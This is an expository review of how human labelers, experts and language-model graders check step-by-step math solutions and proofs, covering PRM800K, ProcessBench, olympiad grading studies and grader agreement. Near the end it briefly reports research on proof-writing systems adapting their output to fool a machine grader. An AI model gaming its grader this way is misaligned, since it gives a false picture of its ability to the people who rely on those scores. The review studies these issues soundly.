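Uesato and colleagues report that 3.4% of the best model's correct answers came with faulty reasoning. That figure is an average over annotators, and the two annotators never both rejected the same solution. Each disagreement means that one annotator missed an error or the other raised a false alarm, and the published rates don't show which. Both kinds of mistake occurred. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" on its way to a correct answer, an error that is easy to miss. The paper also prints five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had rejected, and Uesato and colleagues considered one of them correct because the annotator had only objected to a blank line.

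### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

PRM800K is much larger and covers harder problems, taken from a collection of competition mathematics called MATH. Labelers from the data-labeling company Scale produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions for Lightman and colleagues. The researchers discarded labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training.

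Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. The instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a good step and told labelers to reject any step they felt they needed pencil and paper to check. A correct step that skipped too much algebra could therefore get the same label as an incorrect one.

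One problem in the collection asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The model only states the goal and a plan in its first two steps, which the labeler marked neutral. In the third step, the model claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴. That product is actually 320,000, so the labeler marked the step negative, and the remaining 13 steps got no labels. Labeling took four and a half minutes, including time spent rating some alternatives to the third step. The model's final answer is 320,000. A reader judging the solution as a whole could have rejected it at once, since a factor of 200,000 can't be larger than 200,000.

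In the main phase, labelers had to stop at the first negative step. In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several possible continuations at every point and could write their own step if all were bad. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome because the alternatives were repetitive and labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions.

Before the main phase, every labeler answered 30 screening questions for which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. OpenAI admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round, it mixed 10 to 20 more test questions at random into the ordinary work. It used the results to remove labelers whose work had declined too much and to prepare teaching material about common mistakes.

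The 75% is a minimum for admission, and the labelers' average accuracy may have been much higher. Lightman and colleagues don't report that average, the number of people they turned away or removed, or how often two labelers agreed. Anyone could work out some of these figures by comparing the labelers' answers in the published data, which include a code for each labeler and identify the test questions that OpenAI gave to all of them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

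### The effect of knowing the answer

In each of ten rounds, OpenAI used a reward model to rate many solutions to each problem, then gave labelers the highest-rated ones with a wrong final answer rather than a random sample. The researchers expected to learn most from these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, because the reward model must have misrated at least one step in each. They retrained the reward model on the new labels before the next round.

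Only 13.2% of solutions in the main phase ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the earlier phase. Labelers saw the correct final answer, so they could tell before reading any steps that about seven in eight main-phase solutions were wrong. They did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

Under these conditions, a labeler could reject almost every flawed solution without any skill. Finding the first wrong step still took skill, but it was easier than in ordinary checking, because a labeler who reached the end without finding a mistake knew to look again. Someone without the answer would have accepted the solution. Knowing the answer could also lead a labeler who couldn't find the real mistake to mark a correct step as wrong because it looked doubtful.

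The data contain few solutions with a correct answer and a hidden error, the kind that caused most of the disagreement among DeepMind's annotators. It's also unclear whether mistakes that a reward model fails to detect are especially hard for people to find.

Nobody seems to have measured how much having the correct answer helped the labelers, but Yeadon and colleagues measured its effect on language models that checked physics solutions. Having the answer raised the models' catch rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer, but showed no sign of raising it on solutions with a right answer and a false step.

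Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models false answer keys. When the key matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions that the models rejected fell by 66 percentage points. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions rejected rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new rejections, the model explained the mismatch by reporting a nonexistent error in the middle of the argument. People may be less suggestible, but a faulty answer key would put the same pressure on a labeler.

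### What the 78.2% measures

The best-known result from PRM800K is that a reward model trained on its labels chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of 500 problems kept out of training. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the reward model chose the one it rated highest, and a program compared the final answer with the key. A reward model trained on final answers alone did worse, as did taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on PRM800K scored 72.9%, the one trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

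No labeler judged any of the solutions in these tests. The 78.2% shows that the step labels were useful for training, which they can be even if many are wrong. If labelers accept one false step in five at random, most false steps in the training data are still marked negative, and the reward model can learn to rate similar steps below correct ones. Someone who relies on one labeler's verdict about one solution has no other labels to offset a mistake.

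The comparison between the two kinds of supervision was also flawed, because the final-answer model had learned from about ten times as many solutions, and these were a random sample instead of a selection of convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every model trained on the same solutions. Process supervision did clearly better at every dataset size. But human labels were too expensive for this experiment, so the large reward model supplied the step labels, and the fairest evidence for process supervision involved people only indirectly.

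Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final answers. Without a reward model, their system trained on final answers was wrong 23.5% of the time, and the one that imitated human solutions was wrong 22.3%. Lightman and colleagues think the two studies differ because of scale, since a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

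Uesato and colleagues did find a difference in reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, annotators found errors in 19.8% of those from the system trained on final answers and 11.4% of those from the system that imitated people. The annotators disagreed too much for either figure to be reliable, but the system trained on final answers had the higher error rate whether an error counts when one annotator sees it or only when both do.

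### Campaigns with more qualified annotators

Later researchers wanted labels good enough for testing models, and most hired people with more mathematical training. *ProcessBench* covers problems from grade school to olympiads, while *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses only recent olympiad-level problems. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* more cheaply by having a model alter correct solutions from PRM800K and having people check a sample.

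| | *ProcessBench* | Pandit and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 200 solutions | 6,216 altered or alternative solutions |
| Source of the errors | Made by 12 models | Made by three models | Mostly inserted by GPT-4o |
| People | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree | Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent |
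| Readings | Three to five per solution | One, then three rounds of review | One check of 10% of the items |
| Help | Reference solution | Reference solution, internet, software and language models | Original solution for comparison |
| Discarded | About 30%, mostly for lack of agreement | About 40 of 240, before labeling | Items in the wrong format |

The experts who labeled *ProcessBench* had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They only had to find the earliest error, without solving the problem themselves. Even so, they told the researchers that they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve it, which slowed them down and lowered the quality of their labels. The researchers then gave them reference solutions. The experts' hesitation suggests that even people with years of mathematical training need to understand the whole problem to find a wrong step.

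Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three gave the same label. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions included in the benchmark.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
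| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because experts who all reject a solution may still mark different steps as wrong, while there is only one way to label a solution sound. This difference can't explain why agreement on sound solutions also falls as the problems get harder. For a fifth of the Omni-MATH solutions that eventually counted as sound, at least one of the first three experts had objected.

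These figures also leave out the solutions on which no three experts agreed. With those included, the first three experts agreed on slightly under half of all solutions. The discarded solutions are probably among the hardest to judge, so a checker who does well on *ProcessBench* may do worse on unselected work. The researchers also warn that some labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems.

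Pandit and colleagues spent far more time on each solution. On average, an annotator took 90 minutes to grade one, and reviewers took another 63. This comes to about 16 minutes per step, while OpenAI's instructions allowed 30 seconds to verify a good step. In total, the work took more than 500 hours. The annotators worked for Turing, a company that supplies experts for AI training data.

The extra time went into checks that a quick reader would skip. If a solution used a known theorem, annotators had to confirm that all the theorem's conditions held. If a solution described a second case as "similar", they had to work out whether it was. In one solution to a 2024 olympiad shortlist problem, a model split the possibilities into cases but missed some. The annotators caught this, but one of the stronger freely available models accepted the step.

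Pandit and colleagues also had annotators mark the last step of a proof as wrong if the whole proof missed a case. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, so in the firewood solution the annotators would have rejected 14 × 5 = 70 because the 14 is wrong. Under these rules, 780 of the 1,860 steps were incorrect, but that doesn't mean the models made 780 separate mistakes.

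The paper doesn't report how often reviewers changed a label, so we can't estimate from it how many errors the first annotator missed. The annotators could also consult language models, which makes it harder to tell what they would have found on their own.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert the errors in their benchmark. The volunteers judged at least 92% of the sampled alterations to be correct, so up to about 500 items in the full set could be faulty. Inserted errors can also be less natural than real ones. In one example, the altered solution uses the wrong formula for several steps and then includes a remark that "the mistake" did not change the result.

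Three other volunteers, also with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, took the test on 450 items. They scored 83.8 out of 100, compared with 68.8 for the best model tested, which is now old. The score combines performance on wrong and correct steps, so it isn't the share of errors they caught. Flagging redundant steps also raises the score, even though those steps may be true. Each volunteer judged three of the nine categories, so the results can't show how much they would have agreed or whether one was better than the others.

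None of these campaigns gave the same solutions to people with different levels of training. People with more training mostly got harder problems, and they also had more time and help. DeepMind's screened annotators agreed more often than the doctoral-level experts, but they read easier solutions, and the researchers had first removed the least reliable annotators.

### Stepwise judgments by models

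Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of asking models to find the first wrong step: naming it directly, or judging every step, with the first rejected step counted as the answer. The score is a balanced average of how well a model located errors in flawed solutions and how often it accepted sound ones.

| Model | Asked for the first error | Asked for a verdict on each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
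| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Judging every step generally helped the stronger models. Results for the weaker ones were mixed, and some did much worse. The weakest models accepted nearly every step, regardless of content. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging each step makes a capable model check more carefully but can hurt the performance of one that can't judge the steps well enough. If people behaved the same way, stepwise checking would widen the gap between weak and strong readers. However, the models are from 2025, and a person who skims may have a different problem from a model that accepts everything.

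### Rechecking the labels in PRM800K

No one seems to have published an error rate for PRM800K based on new experts rechecking a random sample. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) comes closest to an audit. It used a language model to sort the steps that people had marked negative by type of error, and dropped any step in which the model found no error. Some of the dropped steps may have been correct ones that people rejected by mistake, but others may have contained errors that the model missed. The model would also have found no error in true steps that were too hard to verify. The procedure couldn't reveal errors that labelers had missed, because it checked only steps they had rejected.

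Most later work treats the human labels as correct. *Athena* (2025), for example, measured the accuracy of automatic labels against the human labels on solutions to 50 PRM800K problems. If a labeler had missed an error that the automatic method caught, this comparison would have counted the automatic label as wrong.

### How far machines have replaced labelers

The usual automatic method of labelling a step needs only an answer key. A program has a language model finish the solution from that step many times and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If the firewood solution continues from "November has 11 days", most attempts will probably end with the wrong number of trees, so the step gets a low score.

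The score depends heavily on the model that finishes the solutions. *Athena* points out that a strong model can reach the right answer even from a wrong step, while a weak one may fail from a correct step. It therefore keeps only the labels on which a strong and a weak model agree. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the method gives a mistaken step too much credit when the model later notices and repairs the mistake.

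In 2024, human labels still had a clear advantage. On *ProcessBench*, a reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, while five other openly available reward models scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Of those five, the ones the researchers could describe in detail had mostly learned from automatic labels. The models also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) likewise credits the quality of human labels for the strong results of a model trained on 264,000 examples from PRM800K. A related model with 1.8 million training examples did even better.

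Human-quality labels still seem to matter for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations were particularly important on *ProcessBench*, where a reward model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

But people now often check samples of labels instead of producing them. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, used a language model to label the steps. The researchers checked 50 labeled examples by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels, while a stronger language model checked 500. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on software testing, people reviewed 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Reviewers who can see the existing label may be inclined to accept it, so the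 true error rate could be higher.

Even gold labels for testing now come partly from language models. Yeadon and colleagues were able to have physicists annotate only 174 of their 237 solutions, but they labelled all 237 through a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels matched on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both marked a wrong step, it was the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which label came from which source.

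Lean offers a different kind of automatic label, because a computer can check each step once a person or program has translated it into Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses these labels to train a checker for mathematics written in ordinary prose. A correct step can fail in Lean if the translation is faulty. An audit of one class of failed steps found that 26 of 30 were correct, so the researchers excluded such classes from the training data.

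The resulting checker often flags an earlier step than the *ProcessBench* experts did. The researchers think this is mostly because their own labels mark the first step that lacks a proper justification, while the *ProcessBench* experts overlooked a missing justification if the solution was still valid. The researchers haven't yet audited the early flags to check this explanation.

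## Expert grading of competition and university proofs written by models

Unlike most trained labelers, people who grade proofs have no final answer to check against. They often have a reference proof, but if the model used a different approach, they have to judge its argument on its own. Since 2025, several research groups have asked former olympiad contestants and people with graduate training to grade model-written proofs. Most had two people grade at least some of the proofs, which gives a rough idea of how often experts overlook an error.

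### Grading on the olympiad scale

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scores each problem from 0 to 7, and a marking scheme lists what earns or loses points. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. The scheme awards:

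- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

A proof that stops after the second item earns at most 3 points, and one with a flaw in the last item earns at most 5.

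For *Proof or Bluff?*, four judges used schemes like this to grade 264 attempts at the six USAMO problems by models that are now long out of date. Each judge had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. The USAMO doesn't publish marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own from solutions on a competition mathematics forum. The judges practiced on three problems from the previous year. Two of them then graded each attempt independently and recorded the first step that was wrong or poorly explained.

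The published scores are averages over the two judges, so they don't show how often the judges differed. The grading was also only partly blind, because the judges graded five models, including the four top scorers, later than the rest and without full anonymity. A judge who expects more from a newer model might be more willing to accept one of its unexplained steps.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts grade 840 proofs for IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. The proofs came from 14 models that each attempted 60 problems. The guidelines describe only four scores (7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less), but the experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues also released 1,000 graded proofs, many by internal models, as IMO-GradingBench. Each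 proof has only one human grade, so readers can't tell from them how much two experts would differ.

Olympiad graders are reportedly usually consistent, because most contestants either solve a problem and get 5 to 7 points or fail and get 0 to 2. This may be less true for proofs written by models, which seldom indicate that the model was stuck, so the grader has to work that out.

Both studies used the same six USAMO problems. The judges in *Proof or Bluff?* gave OpenAI's o3 22% of the points, while those who worked with Luong and colleagues gave it 52%. The second group may have been more lenient, or o3 may have been lucky, since that group graded different attempts and only one per problem.

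### Yes-or-no verdicts on 5,000 proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges with the same kind of olympiad background graded them in four weeks, averaging about 15 proofs each per day. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, gave a short reason and could highlight particular sentences. They could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

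Judges had to accept a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, even if it had a small slip in a calculation or a missing case that was easy to fill in. But they had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious. Because the models were told not to skip steps, judges were to assume that a model that skipped one didn't know how to justify it. Weber's mathematicians, by contrast, looked for a justification themselves when a colleague skipped a step.

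The error in a faulty proof can be easy to miss. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 tried to show that a sum S is at least 2. It proved that S ≥ 3 − T/3 and that T ≥ 3, where T is another quantity, and concluded that S ≥ 3 − 1 = 2. Both inequalities are true, but a larger T makes 3 − T/3 smaller. T ≥ 3 therefore shows that 3 − T/3 is at most 2, so the two inequalities together don't prove that S ≥ 2.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they gave the same verdict on 90.4% of these. Judges marked 43% of all the proofs correct. If that rate also held for the proofs with two judges, the judges would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.8.

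Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge gives the wrong verdict with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, but it counts missed errors and false alarms together. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Suppose that all of them did, and that each judge misses a share m of the flawed proofs. Two judges then disagree about a flawed proof with probability 2m(1 − m). About 57% of the proofs were flawed, so

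0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096

and m is about 9%. On these assumptions, an experienced olympiad judge catches about 91% of flawed proofs.

The true catch rate could be higher, because some disagreements had other causes, or lower, because an error that both judges missed counts as agreement.

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them a summary of each proof, written by o4-mini, another OpenAI model, that listed up to four possible problems. They told the model to be critical and not to give a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

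To test whether the summaries biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade proofs too, and compared how often the judges agreed with it before and after the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that there was no bias. This suggests that judges didn't simply adopt the model's opinion, but they may still have read less carefully where the summary raised no concern. If two judges read the same summary, they may also have overlooked the same errors, which would make the 5% estimate too low.

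### Differences of a point or more

For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues had five experts grade 435 proofs of 145 problems from 0 to 7, instead of just judging them right or wrong. The experts had experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard competition for American undergraduates. A language model wrote the marking schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts used the schemes as guides, so that a valid proof by another route could earn full marks.

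At least two experts graded 41% of the proofs. Their scores, out of 7, were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The rest of the time, they differed by at least 2 points, even though the graders were trained and used the same marking scheme. They settled disagreements by discussion.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target score for each at random, and inserted errors meant to lower it to that score. Two experts then graded the 48 resulting proofs. They gave the same score to 58% and were within one point on 85%. On about three of the 48, they differed by more than two points, which is hard to explain as a difference in strictness. Their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.76.

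People had inserted those errors, so the proofs weren't typical of a model's writing. Ospanov and colleagues also had a language model write flawed proofs that were meant to earn a target score, and two experts graded 50 of them. The experts were within one point of each other on every proof, but the human grade was more than one point away from the target about 17% of the time. The model may have inserted bigger or smaller errors than it was supposed to. Both experts may also have missed the same errors, or judged them the same way but not as the marking scheme intended.

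### Proofs from university courses

Olympiad problems need little theory, and a former contestant has usually seen hundreds of similar ones. University proofs rely on more definitions and theorems, and few graders know every field. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, therefore recruited 48 people with doctoral training and matched them with problems in fields where they had published. The 272 problems come from ten subjects, including algebra, probability and graph theory. Five models attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The experts spent over 1,000 hours on them, or about 45 minutes per proof, usually divided between at least two people.

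The experts chose from six scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A score of 0.25 means a basic failure of logic, and 0.9 means a sound proof with a small fault in presentation. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or above as a pass. The experts also explained each score and marked the errors in the text. Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each problem, to separate mistakes from differences over what a proof may assume. One requires textbook definitions and every step written out, as in a course. The other lets a writer omit whatever a specialist would find trivial. The human experts used only the second. A rule like this would have settled the dispute over the gap argument in Weber's interviews.

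In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders of graduate mathematics judged proofs in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Five models answered 11 problems twice, once when asked directly and once when told to reason step by step, giving 110 answers. The graders had reference solutions and didn't know which model had written each answer. Each grader scored the answers 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders.

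| Graders | Model asked directly | Model told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Each kappa is calculated from only 55 answers, so changing a single verdict moves it by about 0.05. Given that the graders accepted roughly a quarter of the answers, these kappas imply that pairs of graders gave the same verdict on about 80% to 94% of answers, depending on the pair. Most pairs therefore agreed less often than the olympiad judges in the Open Proof Corpus.

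Nader and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to partial credit. One grader may consider an almost complete proof correct and another may not, and both had to convert a score of 0.5 into a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The graders also had difficulty finding the main argument in long answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Its answers averaged 7,611 words when it was told to reason step by step, compared with 310 for GPT-5. But length can't explain all of the disagreement, because the first and third graders agreed more often on the longer set of answers.

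### Verdicts, points and marked sentences

The campaigns differ in almost everything that could affect agreement:

| Campaign | Graders | Proofs | What they recorded | Second grader and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof or Bluff?* | 4 with olympiad training | 264 | 0 to 7, type of first error | For every proof, scores averaged |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 with olympiad training | 5,062 | Correct or incorrect, reason, optional marked sentences | For about 10%, same verdict on 90.4% |
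| Ma and colleagues | 5 with competition experience | 435 | 0 to 7 | For 41%, within one point on 87.5% |
| Luong and colleagues | Experts | 840, and a set of 1,000 | 0 to 7 | One grade per proof in the set of 1,000 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 2 experts | 48 with errors inserted by people | 0 to 7 | For every proof, same score on 58%, within one point on 85% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 48 with doctoral training | Over 1,300 | Six scores from 0 to 1, reason, marked errors | Where possible, a third expert settled disputes |
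| Nader and colleagues | 3 graders of graduate courses | 110 | 0, 0.5 or 1, then a verdict | For every proof, kappa of 0.48 to 0.83 |

No campaign gave the same proofs to people with different levels of training, so the table can't show whether someone with a doctorate catches more errors than a former olympiad contestant, or how either compares with a trained labeler.

Two graders are less likely to give exactly the same score when there are more scores to choose from, so the 58% agreement on eight scores and the 90.4% agreement on two verdicts are not comparable. Luong and colleagues argue that a finer scale makes subjective questions matter less. Two graders who disagree about whether a step needs more explanation might give a 6 and a 7 instead of "incorrect" and "correct".

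A finer scale can also help show why graders disagree. A difference of one point usually suggests that they disagree about how serious an error is. Scores of 1 and 7 suggest that one grader saw a fatal error and the other didn't. Verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" could mean either. The size of the difference doesn't prove its cause, though. A grader who overlooks a small error may be only one point too generous, and two graders who see the same gap may give very different scores because they disagree about whether it ruins the proof.

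The benefit disappears when researchers turn scores back into verdicts, because they set different thresholds. Dekoninck and colleagues counted a proof worth 5 points as correct, and IMO-GradingBench classes it as "almost" correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) required at least 6 points for a pass. If one grader gave a proof 5 points and another gave it 6, they would agree under Dekoninck and colleagues' rule and disagree under Grayzel's, even if they had found the same faults.

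Scores are more useful than pass-or-fail verdicts for choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then had automatic graders choose one per problem. Experts gave the proofs chosen by verdicts an average of 2.48 out of 7. The proofs chosen by ProofGrader, a system that gives scores from 0 to 7, averaged 4.14, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A verdict can't rank two proofs that both pass, but the scale may not explain all of the improvement, because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and used the median of five runs.

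None of this shows that people *find* more errors when they give points. A marking scheme might help by directing them to the hardest step, or it might lead them to reward a proof for containing the expected steps without checking how they connect. To find out, researchers would have to give the same proofs to two groups and ask one to assign points and the other to give verdicts. GTBench used both points and verdicts, but each grader derived the verdict from a score they had already given.

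The sentences that graders mark as wrong are the best evidence of a missed error. If one grader marks a sentence and the other accepts the proof, a third person can check that sentence and decide who was right. These marks would be much more informative if every grader had to mark the error that decided the verdict, but in the Open Proof Corpus this was optional. Graders who agree that a proof is flawed may also mark different sentences, as the annotators in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot often did.

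### When machine graders disagree with experts

In early 2025, when a language model and an expert disagreed about a proof, the expert was almost certainly right. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the OpenAI model o3-mini gave its own attempts an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the judges gave them 0.9. But later that year, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, about as often as one judge matched another. When a model grades this accurately, some of its disagreements with experts will be due to the experts' mistakes.

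Luong and colleagues describe two disagreements between their experts and an automatic grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, a proof showed that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then wrongly concluded that B ≥ C. The expert noticed the error, but the automatic grader missed it.

The second case is less clear. A model solved a geometry problem by an unexpected route, but its main lemma left out a condition and was false as written. Adding the condition repaired the proof, so the expert gave it 6 points. The machine marked the whole proof wrong, which would be correct under Kong and colleagues' rule that a correct proof contains no errors.

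In the coursework that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, the model was also stricter than the teaching assistants, and it took marks off when students left out steps that the course allowed them to skip.

Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's grades had repeatedly differed from the experts' by at least two points. ProofGrader gave too much credit about as often as too little. It gave too much to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but made false central claims. In other cases it deducted points twice for one flaw. Because the researchers were looking for ProofGrader's mistakes, their analysis is little help in estimating how often the experts were wrong.

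Experts may also find errors that a machine grader misses because the system writing the proofs has adapted them to that grader. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), IMO medalists, writers of competition problems and mathematicians graded proofs from a system that repeatedly improves its own work. The paper recommends treating a gap between machine and human scores as a possible sign of such adaptation.

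Grayzel's study comes closest to checking the experts' grading. He had three inexpensive models grade all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench and passed a proof only if all three models passed it. His pass-or-fail results differed from the experts' on 121 proofs. Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of these without giving it any earlier scores.

| | Disputed proofs | Regraded | Sided with the expert | Sided with the machines |
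|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passed, machines failed | 76 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Expert failed, machines passed | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

If GPT-5.5 was always right, the regraded proofs were typical, and the expert was right whenever the machines agreed, then the experts passed about 41 proofs that should have failed, or 6% of all the flawed ones, and failed about 18 that should have passed. This 6% miss rate is close to the 9% that the Open Proof Corpus suggests, although the two estimates use different definitions of a flawed proof.

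This is a rough estimate, because the 6% depends on only 15 regraded proofs. GPT-5.5 is also a model, so it may miss the same errors as the other models. Its decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof could cite a classical theorem without proving it. A human grader who answered that question differently would not have missed an error.

The grading scale also caused some of the disputes. Of the 45 proofs that the experts failed and the machines passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. Grayzel had told the machines to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a mostly correct proof with a real gap had to get either 1, a clear fail, or 6, a pass.

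## Refereeing of research-level proofs written by models

Only a handful of people may be able to judge a proof in a narrow field, and a journal editor has to persuade two or three of them to read it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), an essay on peer review in mathematics, argues that the public expects referees to guarantee correctness, which is what they are least able to guarantee for long proofs. Referees usually also judge whether the result matters and whether the writing is clear. Mathematicians have now tried this kind of refereeing on AI-written proofs, using known problems and anonymous authors, and have published much of what the referees wrote.

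### When the second grader knows less

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems from research mathematicians, ranging from questions for a graduate oral exam to open research questions. The person who wrote a problem grades the models' proofs without knowing which model wrote which. Graders give 0 to 3 points for progress and answer eight yes-or-no questions about errors and achievements.

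To test how reliable the grades are, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders. They gave the same progress score 56% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. In about 15 of the 144 comparisons they were at least two points apart, which on this scale could mean that one saw a complete solution and the other only minor progress. Agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied a lot:

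| Question | Graders agreed |
|---|---|
| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does the answer show understanding of the problem? | 81.5% |
| Does it cite invented facts? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a conceptual error? | 74.0% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

These percentages leave out cases where a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable". If two people each picked a third of the answers at random and reported faulty logic in them, they would agree 56% of the time, so 67% agreement is not much better than chance. The graders could tell whether a model had reached the right result, but often disagreed about whether its argument was sound.

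The second graders knew the questions less well than the people who had written them. Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that second graders sometimes raised false alarms, rejecting a solution because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. Their suspicion was reasonable, because models do invent theorems. This is rare evidence about how mathematicians with different knowledge of a problem judge the same model-written proof. Schmitt and colleagues don't report how often these false alarms happened, or how often a second grader accepted a flawed proof.

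### A week of proofs and a message board

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, started without formal referees. In February 2026 its organizers posted ten problems they had solved but not yet published, and gave AI companies and the public a week to try them. Mathematicians then discussed the answers on a message board. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

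Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's ten proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the proofs are hard to verify without expert review, and OpenAI had to reverse its verdict on one of them.

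The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". The models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, found the mistakes hard to judge because no human who knew what all the words meant would make them. Tao made much the same complaint about AI proofs.

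### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems. Nature described this batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, answers missing from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

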